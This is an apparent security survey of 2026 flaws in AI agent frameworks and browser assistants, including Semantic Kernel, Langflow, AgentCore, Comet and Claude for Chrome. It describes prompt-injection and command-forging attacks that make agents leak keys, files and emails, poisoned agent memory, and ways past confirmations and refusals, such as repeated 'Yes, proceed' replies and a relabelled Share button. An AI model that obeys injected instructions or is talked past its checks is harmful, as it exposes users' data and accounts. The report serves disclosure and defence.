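Other flaws have exposed similar secrets. An IBM bulletin describes a Langflow knowledge-base component that checked paths on some routes but not when it added or retrieved documents. The bulletin lists the key that signs Langflow's sessions among the files that attackers might read. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25052* (2026) describes an n8n flaw that let users with permission to edit workflows read files from the server and take over any account. These attackers needed a login, but it could have much less access than they eventually gained.

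### How many n8n servers were at risk

Attias estimated that Ni8mare affected 100,000 servers but did not explain the figure. Shadowserver's scans roughly support it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Shadowserver first found more than 105,000 vulnerable installations out of over 230,000, and later about 59,500. Censys, searching by version number, found only 26,512 exposed hosts.

An attack requires a vulnerable version of n8n, a form that the attacker can reach, and a way to get the file back. King, of the security firm Horizon3.ai, searched an index of internet-connected machines and found about 70,000 n8n installations, of which 76 showed signs of n8n's chat component. He reports that none of the firm's customers had a vulnerable configuration, and thinks that most organisations need not make this patch their top priority.

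King's count of 76 is probably too low, because the search would miss a chat window on a page that the index had not covered, and it did not look for forms that return files. But King is right that the 100,000 figure counts servers running a vulnerable version, and probably far fewer had a workflow that an attacker could use.

CVSS scorers are instructed to assume that the software is set up in the vulnerable way, so this flaw could receive the maximum severity score of 10.0 even if few installations meet the conditions.

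Attackers have tried to exploit this flaw. Baines reports in *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry* that VulnCheck added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 January 2026, two days after the flaw was published. *CVE-2026-21858 (GCVE-0-2026-21858)*, a record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes activity on Shadowserver's decoys from late January to 20 July, labelled as attempts with 70% confidence. This is good evidence that attackers were looking for vulnerable servers, but much weaker evidence that anyone reached an administrator's session by the route Attias demonstrated.

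### Conflicting versions and a seven-week silence

The flaw affects n8n from version 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.121.0. The first public description listed the affected versions only as "below 1.121.0", and OpenCVE's change history shows that the starting version was added on 8 January. Censys still gives the broader range, but the only harm is that some owners of very old installations will check for a flaw they do not have.

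*CVE-2026-21858 aka Ni8mare* (Olyniychuk, 2026) gives the affected range as 1.65.0 and earlier, which is almost the reverse of the correct range. This mistake is more dangerous because someone running version 1.100 would have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

Attias reported the flaw on 9 November 2025, and n8n released the fix on 18 November. n8n and Cyera published the details on 7 January 2026, 50 days after the fix. n8n says it waited to give customers time to update, and that an earlier announcement would probably have led to widespread attacks.

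The delay left servers unpatched for longer, because people who run their own n8n servers had no particular reason to treat the November release as urgent. Shadowserver counted over 105,000 vulnerable installations after those seven weeks, and the number fell by more than 40% once the flaw was public. However, Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) notes that another researcher published a working exploit on the day of the announcement. Without the delay, attackers could have had an exploit while even more servers were unpatched.

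n8n's notice is also unclear about its own cloud service. It states in one place that the company had already upgraded every cloud installation, and in another that it would do so within the next 12 hours.

### The n8n flaw that needs a login

n8n published CVE-2026-21877 at almost the same time. According to Rapid7's *n8n:CVE-2026-21877* (2026), a user who can create workflows could use n8n's Git node, which works with code repositories, to write files elsewhere on the server. As with the Langflow flaw, a file in the right place can lead to remote code execution.

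The flaw scores 9.9, compared with 10.0 for Ni8mare, even though the attacker needs an account. GCVE's *GHSA-V364-RW7M-3263* (2026), a copy of n8n's advisory, confirms that the flaw affected both n8n's cloud service and self-hosted servers. It advises operators who cannot upgrade to disable the Git node and limit access for untrusted users.

An attacker who has used Ni8mare to forge an administrator's session meets the login requirement. Baines lists CVE-2026-21877 among several flaws that attackers could combine with Ni8mare. They would not need a second flaw on a server that offers the command node, because an administrator can already run commands there. The Git node flaw matters more where the operator has disabled the command node, or where an ordinary user wants more access than their account allows.

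Baines suspects that attackers have already combined Ni8mare with another n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, which requires a login. CISA listed that flaw as exploited in March 2026. Attackers who scan the internet for targets are unlikely to have an account on each server, so Baines infers that they use Ni8mare to get past the login. The inference is reasonable, and the exploit published in January combined the same two flaws, but Baines does not report seeing an attacker do this.

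n8n fixed Ni8mare in version 1.121.0 but did not fix the Git node flaw until 1.121.3, so an operator who installed only the first update was still exposed to any user with permission to create workflows.

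## Injected text that reaches an agent's tools

To use Ni8mare, an attacker had to be able to reach a form on the n8n server. With prompt injection, the attacker may have no access to the server at all. They write a sentence somewhere the agent will read it, and the model turns it into a tool call. This takes three steps:

1. The text enters the model's context, the full input that the framework assembles for each run.
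2. The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, the values the tool needs, such as a city name or a file path.
3. The framework runs the call with its own permissions.

In every case below, step 2 goes wrong because the model acts on a stranger's instruction. Developers can make that less likely but cannot rule it out. They have much more control over whose text gets in at step 1 and what the framework will run at step 3.

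### A city name that ran as Python

In a post on 7 May, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws that its researchers had found in its framework, Semantic Kernel. In both cases, the framework trusted an argument that the model had written. Both flaws now have fixes.

CVE-2026-26030 was in the Python version of the framework. The researchers demonstrated it with a small hotel-finding agent that kept its data in an in-memory vector store, a collection that the program holds in working memory and can search by similarity of meaning. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework filters out hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest.

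To do the filtering, the framework wrote a one-line Python function that compared each hotel's city with the requested one, and executed it. It built the line by pasting the model's argument between two quotation marks. If the argument contained a quotation mark of its own, the city name ended early and Python treated the rest as code. With a single prompt, the researchers got the model to supply such an argument, and the Windows calculator opened on the machine running the agent. (Researchers often open the calculator as harmless proof that they can run any program.)

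The attack therefore injects text into both the prompt and the line of Python. The prompt injection has no complete fix, but the Python injection is the same mistake as SQL injection and has the same remedy.

Semantic Kernel's developers had added three protections. The framework accepted only a single-expression function, rejected code containing any name on a list of dangerous ones, and ran the result with Python's built-in functions removed. The researchers' code got past all three. It was a valid single expression and used several names that weren't on the list. It didn't need the built-in functions because it started from a basic Python object and worked through the language's internal class structure to reach the part that loads other modules.

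The blocklist had another gap, which the researchers did not need. It checked only one of the two ways Python offers to refer to part of an object. Microsoft calls blocklists "inherently fragile" in a language as flexible as Python.

The fix relies mainly on allowlists. The filter may now contain only safe constructs such as comparisons and simple arithmetic, may call only approved functions, and may refer by name only to the record being examined. A shorter blocklist remains as a fourth layer. Developers may not discover that a blocklist omits something dangerous until an attack, whereas leaving something harmless off an allowlist makes a search fail, which users report.

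The flaw affects only agents that run a version before 1.39.4 and use the in-memory store for search with its default settings. Microsoft (2026) published the flaw in a separate record on 10 March, two months before the detailed post. Upgrading does not reveal whether an agent was attacked earlier, so Microsoft advises operators to work out how long they ran a vulnerable version and look for unexpected programs that the agent started during that time.

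### A download tool the model should not have had

The other Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an attacker escape a sandbox. One of the framework's plugins lets an agent write and run Python in an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud, where the code cannot touch the computer running the agent. But the plugin's helper functions for uploading and downloading files run on the agent's computer.

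Developers using Semantic Kernel label a function to let the model call it. In the .NET version, someone had accidentally labeled the download function. The framework therefore listed it among the model's tools, along with an unchecked argument that set where on the computer to save the file.

An attacker could exploit this by using an injected prompt to make the agent first create a malicious script inside the sandbox, where it could do no harm, and then download it into the Windows Startup folder. The script would run the next time the user logged in. As with the Langflow upload flaw, the attacker only had to put a file where another program would execute it.

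The upload function had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path, so an injected prompt could make the agent copy private keys or saved credentials from the computer into the sandbox.

Microsoft's developers fixed the download flaw in .NET version 1.71.0 by removing the label, so the model can no longer call the function. They also added a check that the save location is inside a permitted folder, in case a developer's own code passes on a bad path. The equivalent checks for uploads are optional, so a developer who upgrades but does not turn them on may still have an upload function that accepts any path.

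Microsoft concludes that developers should treat any tool argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it, just as web developers already do with form fields. Developers can easily forget this with agents because the argument comes from their own model and is nearly always a sensible value such as "Paris".

### A spreadsheet agent with Python switched on

Langflow's CSV agent, which answers questions about CSV files, had a tool that ran Python the model wrote. This was by design, unlike in Semantic Kernel, where running the model's text as code was an accident.

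The tool comes from LangChain, another framework that Langflow uses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail*, Langflow hardcoded LangChain's "allow dangerous code" setting to true, which automatically gave every CSV agent the Python tool. Anyone who could inject text into the agent's prompt could therefore run Python and operating-system commands on the Langflow server.

The failure was again at step 3, but checking the tool's argument would not have helped, because the argument is supposed to be a program and a malicious program can look much like a useful one. Langflow's developers would have had to run the code in a sandbox or leave the tool off until an operator turned it on. The setting's name suggests that LangChain's developers wanted someone to turn the tool on deliberately, but Langflow's developers had turned it on for everyone.

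OSV's *PYSEC-2026-376* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8, on the assumption that the attacker needs no account. That assumption holds if the flow is open to the public or the server logs users in automatically. If an operator offers the agent only to staff, an outsider has to get text to it another way, perhaps inside a file that an employee uploads.

Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.8.0, so operators who upgraded to 1.9.0 because of the public-flow attacks also have this fix. MITRE's official CVE record, *CVE-2026-27966*, includes CISA's assessment of 26 February 2026. By then, CISA had found a published demonstration of the exploit but no attacks. It judged that attackers could automate the exploit and gain total control.

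### Coding agents in build pipelines

Many software projects use GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically when something happens in a code repository. Some of these programs are now agents, which might review pull requests (proposed changes to the code) or sort issues (bug reports from users). Anyone with a GitHub account can usually submit either to a public repository.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on such agents called Comment and Control. According to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, he first found the pattern in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security problems. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test agents from other companies. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports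 that the attack also worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

The attack on Anthropic's tool followed the three steps closely. Guan typed an instruction into the title of a pull request, which the tool included in its prompt. The model ran a shell command that revealed the program's environment variables, including the API key the tool used to reach the model. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that the agent then posted the key as a comment on the pull request. The stolen values also appeared in the run's log, which Guan thinks maintainers rarely check.

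Guan used GitHub both to deliver the instruction and to receive the stolen key, without the server of their own that attackers usually need. A company can block connections to unknown servers, but blocking GitHub would also stop the agent from posting its reviews.

Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4, up from the original 9.3, and paid Guan a $100 bounty. It replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", added security warnings to the documentation, and blocked the shell command that lists running processes. That command can also display environment variables, but a shell usually offers several other ways to read them, so blocking it has the same weakness as Semantic Kernel's blocklist. Keeping the key out of any process the agent can inspect would fix the cause.

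By default, GitHub does not expose secrets to pull requests from forks, according to OODA Loop. This limits the attack and protects many public projects, because outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. But some maintainers choose a setting that provides the secrets, because their agent cannot work without a key. The default also does not protect agents that respond to issues, which do not come from forks. Google's tool, for example, puts the issue's title and body into its prompt. In February 2026, two months before Guan's post, attackers got into the release process of Cline, another coding agent, starting with an issue title.

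### One agent that opened a whole region

Guan's attack stole keys that belonged to one repository. In October 2026 the security firm Zenity published *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for running agents. By chatting with one public agent, Zenity's researchers obtained credentials that worked on every AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region (a geographical group of AWS data centres).

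AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine. A metadata service inside the machine gives programs temporary credentials so that developers do not have to store permanent ones. The researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for fetching web addresses. When they asked it in the chat to fetch the credentials from the metadata service and send them to a server they controlled, it did. A shell tool worked equally well. Zenity blames the platform because any tool that can make a network request could reach the service.

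The credentials also worked outside AWS, so the researchers could use them from their own computers, where the separation between virtual machines no longer restricted them. Their access depended on the agent's role, the set of permissions that AWS attaches to a program. The default role covered all AgentCore resources in the region, although the agent needed only its own.

| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did with it |
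|---|---|
| List logs | Found every agent in the region and its memory store |
| Read software images | Downloaded other agents' programs, including source code |
| Call agents | Used internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| Read sessions | Read other users' private conversations |
| Create and delete events | Changed conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Fetch stored secrets | Obtained API keys and OAuth secrets for connected services |

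Cornelißen points out that only the first step is new, because cloud teams have dealt with stolen metadata credentials and overly broad roles for years. Reaching the metadata service used to require a flaw in a web application, but here it took only a sentence in a chat.

The change to long-term memory may be the hardest to undo. AgentCore agents can keep notes from one conversation to the next. Through notes they added, the researchers told other agents to visit an address the researchers controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the notes would stay until someone found and deleted them. Constantin reported that poisoned memory also featured among four attacks on agents that different research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026.

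Zenity reported the metadata problem to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February AWS moved AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service, which requires a program to obtain a session token before requesting credentials. That stops the simplest requests, though an agent with a shell could in principle request the token and then the credentials. In April AWS closed the first report as "informative", a label for reports that need no fix.

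AWS took longer to fix the role, and its permissions had not changed when Zenity checked on 22 June. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026), published the same day, separately demonstrated that the role in AgentCore's starter toolkit let an attacker move from one agent to others. Torkura co-founded a cloud security company and Zenity sells security for agents, so both benefit if the problem looks serious. But they describe the same flaw, and by 29 September AWS had removed the permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and fetch stored secrets.

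AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability, and a spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". That fairly describes the metadata service, which exists to give credentials to programs on the machine, but it is a weaker defence of the default role. AWS later removed the role's most dangerous permissions, which suggests that ordinary agents did not need them. Customers who set up agents before the change should still check their roles, since the new default may not alter roles that already exist in their accounts.

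### A meeting invitation that opened local files

A browser agent is exposed because it reads pages and messages from strangers (step 1) and can act on every site where the user is logged in (step 3). On 3 March, Zenity (2026) disclosed a family of flaws in browsers with such agents, which it named PleaseFix, and demonstrated them on Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity.

The first attack, described in Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, used a calendar invitation containing instructions for the agent. After the user accepted the meeting, Comet's agent looked through folders on the user's computer, opened files and sent their contents to the attacker. Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click", meaning the user does nothing beyond a routine task.

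A web page's own code could not have done this, because browsers do not let a site's code read files on the visitor's disk. But the user can open those files in a browser window, and the agent acts as the user. Origin rules therefore do little to stop an injected browser agent, which can read text in one place and copy it to another.

The second attack, which Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes in a companion post, took over an account with the password manager 1Password. The agent used the already unlocked 1Password extension in the user's browser to change settings and extract secrets. The attack did not exploit any flaw in 1Password. Comet then gave the user a harmless answer to the original request, so nothing looked wrong.

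According to Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details ‘PleaseFix’ Flaws in Agentic Browsers*, Zenity reported the flaws to Perplexity on 22 October 2025, more than four months before publication. BeyondMachines reports that Perplexity responded with what it called a "hard boundary" that stops the agent from opening local file paths. The boundary does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so it should hold however the attacker phrases the invitation. 1Password published advice on making its settings safer. This leaves more of the protection to the user, because a password manager that fills in logins for the agent has to be unlocked while the agent works.

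SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) reports that Zenity considers the underlying problem an "agent trust failure" that comes from how these browsers work. Any browser agent that reads untrusted pages shares the risk at step 2. But both detailed demonstrations are on Comet, and the first would have failed on a competing browser that already blocked its agent from accessing local files.

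### How often injections succeed

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often. To measure that, testers run many attacks against an agent and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

In 2025, Anthropic published early results from 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, that it ran against its own browser assistant. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic has since replaced the model, so the figure is out of date.

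Even as history, 23.6% is less precise than it looks. If the cases were 123 independent trials, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error would give:

1.96 × √(0.236 × 0.764 / 123) = 0.075

The true rate for attacks of this kind would then lie between about 16% and 31%. But cases from the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. At the extreme, if every case in a scenario had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 29 trials and the range would widen to about 8% to 39%.

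Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on which tools the agent has, which safeguards are on, and what counts as success. For example, an agent might open a malicious link but refuse to type in a password. The rates depend most on whether attackers are allowed to try again after seeing a defence work.

The same attack can also have different results on the same agent. The security firm AuthMind placed a text file with hidden instructions in a cloud storage folder that an agent monitored. On some runs the agent noticed that the instructions were unusual and stopped, and on others it carried them out completely. AuthMind does not report how often each outcome occurred, and it sells products for this problem, but the result is unsurprising because models usually choose each piece of their output partly at random. A single refusal in testing is therefore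 weak evidence that an agent will refuse the same attack again.

### Why a low rate still matters

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the others, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent that reads a company's support inbox follows 1% of injected instructions, an attacker's chance of success rises from 1% with one email to about 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99^100). Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, and one success may be enough. In AgentCorruption, a single conversation yielded credentials for every agent in the region.

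Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Success rates may differ widely between tasks even when the average is 1%. Suppose that the agent follows 2% of injected instructions in half of its tasks and none in the other half. An attacker who sends 100 emails that all lead to the same task then has a 43% chance of at least one success, because half the time they have picked a task where nothing works. After 500 emails the formula gives more than 99%, but the true chance cannot rise above 50%.

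An attacker who sees how the agent replies can rewrite the next email, so later attempts may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Defenders may block a sender after noticing a few strange messages, but they have less chance to do so when a failed attempt leaves no trace, or when a successful one ends with a normal-looking answer, as it did in Comet.

The attempts may also be spread over many victims. If 100 companies run the same model in the same framework, a text that works on one will probably work on most of the others. Suppose only one text in a hundred works, but it works everywhere. An attacker who sends a single text to all 100 companies then has a 1% chance of getting into all of them, whereas the formula gives a 63% chance of getting into at least one. The average number of break-ins is the same in both cases, but here they all happen at once.

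For these reasons, testers who want to know what happens after 100 attempts should run all 100 and let the attacker change the text between attempts. Putting a single-attempt rate into the formula gives only a rough estimate.

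## Browser assistants that accept commands from the wrong sender

The calendar attack on Comet worked because the model followed instructions in text it should have treated as data. At the 2026 Black Hat conference, Zenity used the same trick on five well-known browser assistants, according to Notebookcheck. In the attacks below, the attacker instead gets a command into the channel that normally carries the user's requests, so even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would have reason to obey.

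### A privileged part that obeys a web page

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports on research by Forever Security, an endpoint security company, that divides these assistants into a "body" and a "brain". The body runs inside the browser and, depending on the product, can see the screen, click, open files or use the camera. The brain runs on the vendor's servers and sends commands to the body through a single web page that the body trusts. Chrome's assistant trusts gemini.google.com, and Comet's trusts perplexity.ai.

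A web page is an unsafe source of commands because its owner's code may run alongside code from third parties and from any extension with access to the site. An assistant that checks only the page's address accepts commands from all of them, so an attacker who gets code into the page can send commands as the user.

Researchers have attacked these assistants both from an ordinary website, which the victim only has to visit, and from another extension that the attacker controls in the victim's browser.

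### ShadowPrompt: any website could submit a prompt

The security firm Koi found the first kind of flaw in Claude for Chrome, which had over three million users, and named it ShadowPrompt. The attack depended on one flaw in the extension and another in a supplier's code, which fitted together as follows:

1. Claude for Chrome accepted messages from web pages on claude.ai. One type of message carried a prompt, which Anthropic used to demonstrate the assistant to new users. The extension accepted this message from every subdomain of claude.ai and passed the prompt to the model.
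2. Anthropic uses a CAPTCHA, a test that tells people from bots, made by Arkose Labs. The CAPTCHA's code was on a subdomain of claude.ai, so an outside supplier's code could send prompts to the assistant just as Anthropic's own site could.
3. Old versions of the CAPTCHA were still online, and one had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run their own code in someone else's page. The old version accepted messages from any website without checking the sender, and it displayed text from those messages in a way that let the text contain code.
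4. An attacker's website could load the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and send it such a message. The attacker's code then ran on the claude.ai subdomain and sent a prompt to the extension.

The prompt appeared in the assistant's sidebar as a request from the user. In Koi's demonstration, a malicious site used the prompt to obtain a persistent access token for the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts. Koi says the victim did not have to click on or approve anything.

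Anthropic's list of allowed senders was so broad that an old CAPTCHA page could command the assistant. An attacker who broke into that page could therefore do the same, though the page would normally contain little worth taking.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a fix that makes the extension accept messages only from the exact origin https://claude.ai, and Koi verified three days later that its attack no longer worked. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still exposed while the faulty CAPTCHA was online. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on 19 February, and Koi confirmed in a final test on 24 February that both problems were gone. Versions 1.0.41 and later of the extension include Anthropic's fix.

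### ClaudeBleed: the right page, the wrong script

The exact-origin check keeps out other websites, but code from another extension can run on claude.ai itself. In April 2026 the browser security company LayerX used this to take control of Claude for Chrome, in an attack that became known as ClaudeBleed.

A content script normally runs separately from the page's code. Chrome also lets an extension run a script as part of the page, and then reports the page's origin as the sender of the script's messages. LayerX wrote a small extension that ran such a script on claude.ai to send prompts to Claude for Chrome. The assistant checked which site a message came from but could not identify who had written the script that sent it.

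LayerX stresses that its extension had no special permissions, which is true of the permission list in the manifest. But the developer still has to name claude.ai as a site where the script runs, and Chrome normally warns users at installation that such an extension can read and change data there. The Hacker News (2026) is more exact, saying that the attack requires an extension that can already run a script on claude.ai.

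According to CyberScoop, LayerX researcher Aviad Gispan said he could run any prompt he wanted. LayerX made the assistant share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email as the user, and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. In another test, the assistant summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address, and deleted the sent message.

Two safeguards initially hindered the attack. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the script could answer for the user, and repeatedly sending "Yes, proceed" eventually worked, even when Claude had asked for a more specific reply. Claude also refused to share an organisation's files with outsiders. LayerX got past this by removing words such as "private" from the page Claude saw, renaming the "Share" button "Request feedback", and telling Claude to click it.

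The renamed button is weaker evidence than the other examples that an extension gains new powers. Changing a label normally requires running a script on the page that has the button, and an extension that can do that on Google Drive could press "Share" itself. The example still shows that an assistant cannot safely judge an action by the wording on a page that someone else can edit.

### A partial fix

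LayerX reported ClaudeBleed on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that an upcoming release would remove the code that received these messages. But version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, still had that code. Anthropic had instead added an approval step in the assistant's side panel, where other extensions cannot click.

LayerX found two ways around the approval step. The attack still worked if the user had switched Claude for Chrome from "Ask before acting", the default, to "Act without asking". An extension could also open a separate side panel that behaved as if the user had chosen "Act without asking", whatever the user's real setting.

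Anthropic made a more important change later in May. According to The Hacker News, the company stopped outside callers from supplying their own text and limited them to nine fixed tasks. That removed the most dangerous part of ClaudeBleed, the ability to send any prompt, but the assistant still accepted commands from a page that other extensions could control.

LayerX proposes three fixes. The first is for the page to sign its requests to the extension, but a script running as part of the page can generally use whatever secret the page signs with. The second is to tie each approval to one specific action. The third is for the extension to accept messages only from named extensions and no longer from websites. This is the soundest of the three because it stops web pages from sending the extension commands. Anthropic's original plan to delete the receiving code would have done much the same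 for this channel.

### A click that nobody made

Another extension could use a forged click to start any of nine tasks in Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold Security reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May, and it became public in July. Three of the tasks are practice prompts for new users, three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

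Claude for Chrome starts a task when the user clicks a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether each click came from a user or a script, but the extension did not check this. A script on the page could therefore create the button, choose a task and simulate the click.

Manifold demonstrated this by entering six lines of code in the browser's developer console on claude.ai, which opened the assistant's panel with the chosen task loaded. In the default mode, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, and Manifold scores the flaw at 7.7. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs immediately, and the score rises to 9.6.

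The attacker cannot change the wording of a task, which limits the harm considerably. However, the tasks work on text that strangers can write. TechRadar describes one in which Claude reads the user's inbox, looks for promotional messages and clicks on their unsubscribe links. An attacker could email the victim a prompt injection, then use a simulated click to choose when Claude reads it. Manifold did not demonstrate this attack.

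Manifold's second finding concerns the side panel, which decides whether to skip all approvals by reading a setting in its own URL. Only the extension can currently open the panel with that setting, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit it. Anthropic closed the report as informative for that reason. This reasoning has some merit, but LayerX had obtained an unapproved session through the same start-up process only weeks earlier. Manifold would prefer the panel to always start in "Ask before acting" mode.

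Anthropic also closed the report on simulated clicks because it was tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Yet according to The Hacker News, Anthropic had marked its internal report on that problem as resolved before 9 June. Manifold checked version 1.0.80 on 7 July and found that the relevant code had not changed since its first report, eight releases earlier. The Hacker News checked all 90 code bundles in the same version and confirmed that both weaknesses were still there. It found no patch, CVE or advisory as of 14 July.

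Users can protect themselves by turning off "Act without asking" and removing extensions that can read or change data on claude.ai. Manifold recommends that Anthropic add one line of code to ignore simulated clicks. This would stop the attack as demonstrated, but a script that controls the page could still place the button where the user is about to click. The user would then make a real click without knowing what it would start.

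### BragJack: one method, five products

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on Claude for Chrome and the assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon. The attacks required an extension with two common permissions, both used by ad blockers. One lets an extension change web pages, and the other, declarativeNetRequest, lets it change the browser's network traffic. Together they let Weizman put his own code into the page that each assistant trusts.

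The Chrome attack was already known. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it to Google on 23 October 2025 and published it in March 2026 as CVE-2026-0628. Unit 42 explains most clearly why this is a flaw even though browsers routinely let extensions change web pages.

Chrome loads the Gemini web app in a side panel and lets it read local files, take screenshots, and use the camera and microphone so that Gemini can help with complex tasks. The same app also runs in an ordinary tab, where extensions are allowed to alter it but gain no special powers by doing so. Chrome's developers had not stopped extensions from altering the copy in the panel, so an extension could inject code there and use the powers Chrome had given to Gemini.

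The table lists what Forever Security says it could do with each product, as The Hacker News reported it.

| Product | What the extension could do | CVE | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone, obtain the browser profile | CVE-2026-0628 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control the AI agent, read local files, take screenshots, obtain the browser profile and browsing history | None | $7,000 |
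| Edge | Control the AI agent | CVE-2026-55945 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the AI agent | None | $900 |
| Claude for Chrome | Control the AI agent | None | $600 |

Comet was the worst case because Perplexity built the whole browser around its agent and gave the agent broad powers. Forever Security lists all five attacks as needing no clicks, but in Unit 42's account of the Chrome attack, the user first had to open the Gemini panel.

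Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports a demonstration in which an attacker made an agent summarise the user's emails and send them to the attacker. Forever Security calls the technique "prompt forcing". The attacker writes the entire request instead of hiding a sentence in a document, can read the model's reply, and can pose as the user to answer any doubts in it.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, in version 143.0.7499.192, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July, in version 150.0.4078.48. CISA scores the Chrome flaw at 8.8, while the Edge flaw has a score of 4.2. It is less clear whether Comet, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome have been fixed. Their makers paid bounties, which suggests that they accepted the findings, but the details rest on Forever Security's own account. Trent mentions patches only from Google and Microsoft, so users of the other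 three products have no published version number to check against.

### From a browser tab to the computer

Most of these attacks stay inside the browser. In November 2026 Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, described one that runs commands on the computer itself.

Anthropic's Claude Desktop application includes an agent that can work with local files and run commands. Its Dispatch feature lets users send the agent tasks from their phones. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, although the website had no visible link to Dispatch. A script running on claude.ai could therefore send tasks to the desktop agent.

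According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the attack requires the victim to have an extension that can run scripts on claude.ai and to be logged in to both the website and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch turned on. The computer must also be awake with Claude Desktop open.

Weizman's script sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but a follow-up message written as if by the user got it to continue. Claude asked for approval before acting, but its requests appeared on the web page that the script controlled. Once a second, the script clicked any "Allow" button it found. The package then opened the calculator. A hostile package could have stolen files or installed a backdoor, within Claude's permissions on the computer.

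The approval step failed in Dispatch because Anthropic had put the request where the sender of a command could also approve it. An extension would have found it much harder to answer a request on the desktop, outside the browser. In Claude for Chrome, the request appears in a side panel that other extensions cannot reach, so it can still stop an attack.

Weizman ran the test with the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer. He argues that an extension on a home computer could also command a work laptop if someone uses the same Claude account on both. This is plausible because Dispatch is designed to connect devices, but he has not demonstrated it. Forever Security says it has seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on on its customers' work computers. Weizman says that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also allow the attack, but he has not yet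 published a test of either.

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later but closed the report as a duplicate of a problem it had found itself. The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. It had not done so when The Hacker News covered the flaw on 6 November. According to Anthropic's help page, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing users could keep using it "for now". The researchers said the attack still worked.

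An attacker may be able to reach a browser assistant without using a web page. In *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, Hand (2026) found a named pipe, a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data, on a workstation that ran Claude's extension. The pipe was part of the link between Claude and the browser, and its settings gave every user of the machine access. Such a channel needs the same protection as messages from a website, because the program at the other end may not be the one its developers intended.

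### What a malicious extension gains

All of the extension attacks start with a malicious or compromised extension in the victim's browser. A sceptic can reasonably object that the victim's security has already failed, since such an extension can read and change web pages and act in the user's logged-in accounts. Weizman accepts that this is "already a serious compromise". Unit 42 acknowledges that security researchers often find extension attacks uninteresting because the victim must first install the extension.

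Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the extension could do without the assistant.

| Attacker's aim | Extension alone | Through an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Read and change sites where the extension can run | Yes | No assistant needed |
| Reach mail and documents on other sites | No | Demonstrated with Claude for Chrome |
| Read files on the computer | Not by default | Demonstrated with Chrome and Comet |
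| Use the camera and microphone without asking | No | Demonstrated with Chrome |
| Run commands on the computer | Not by default | Demonstrated with Dispatch |
| Run commands on another computer | No | Described for Dispatch |

The objection is strongest for an extension that can already run on every site. It can open the user's Gmail page and copy the messages itself, so it gains little except convenience by hijacking Claude for Chrome. The attacker can write one sentence in English instead of separate code for each website, and the resulting activity may look like the assistant's normal work.

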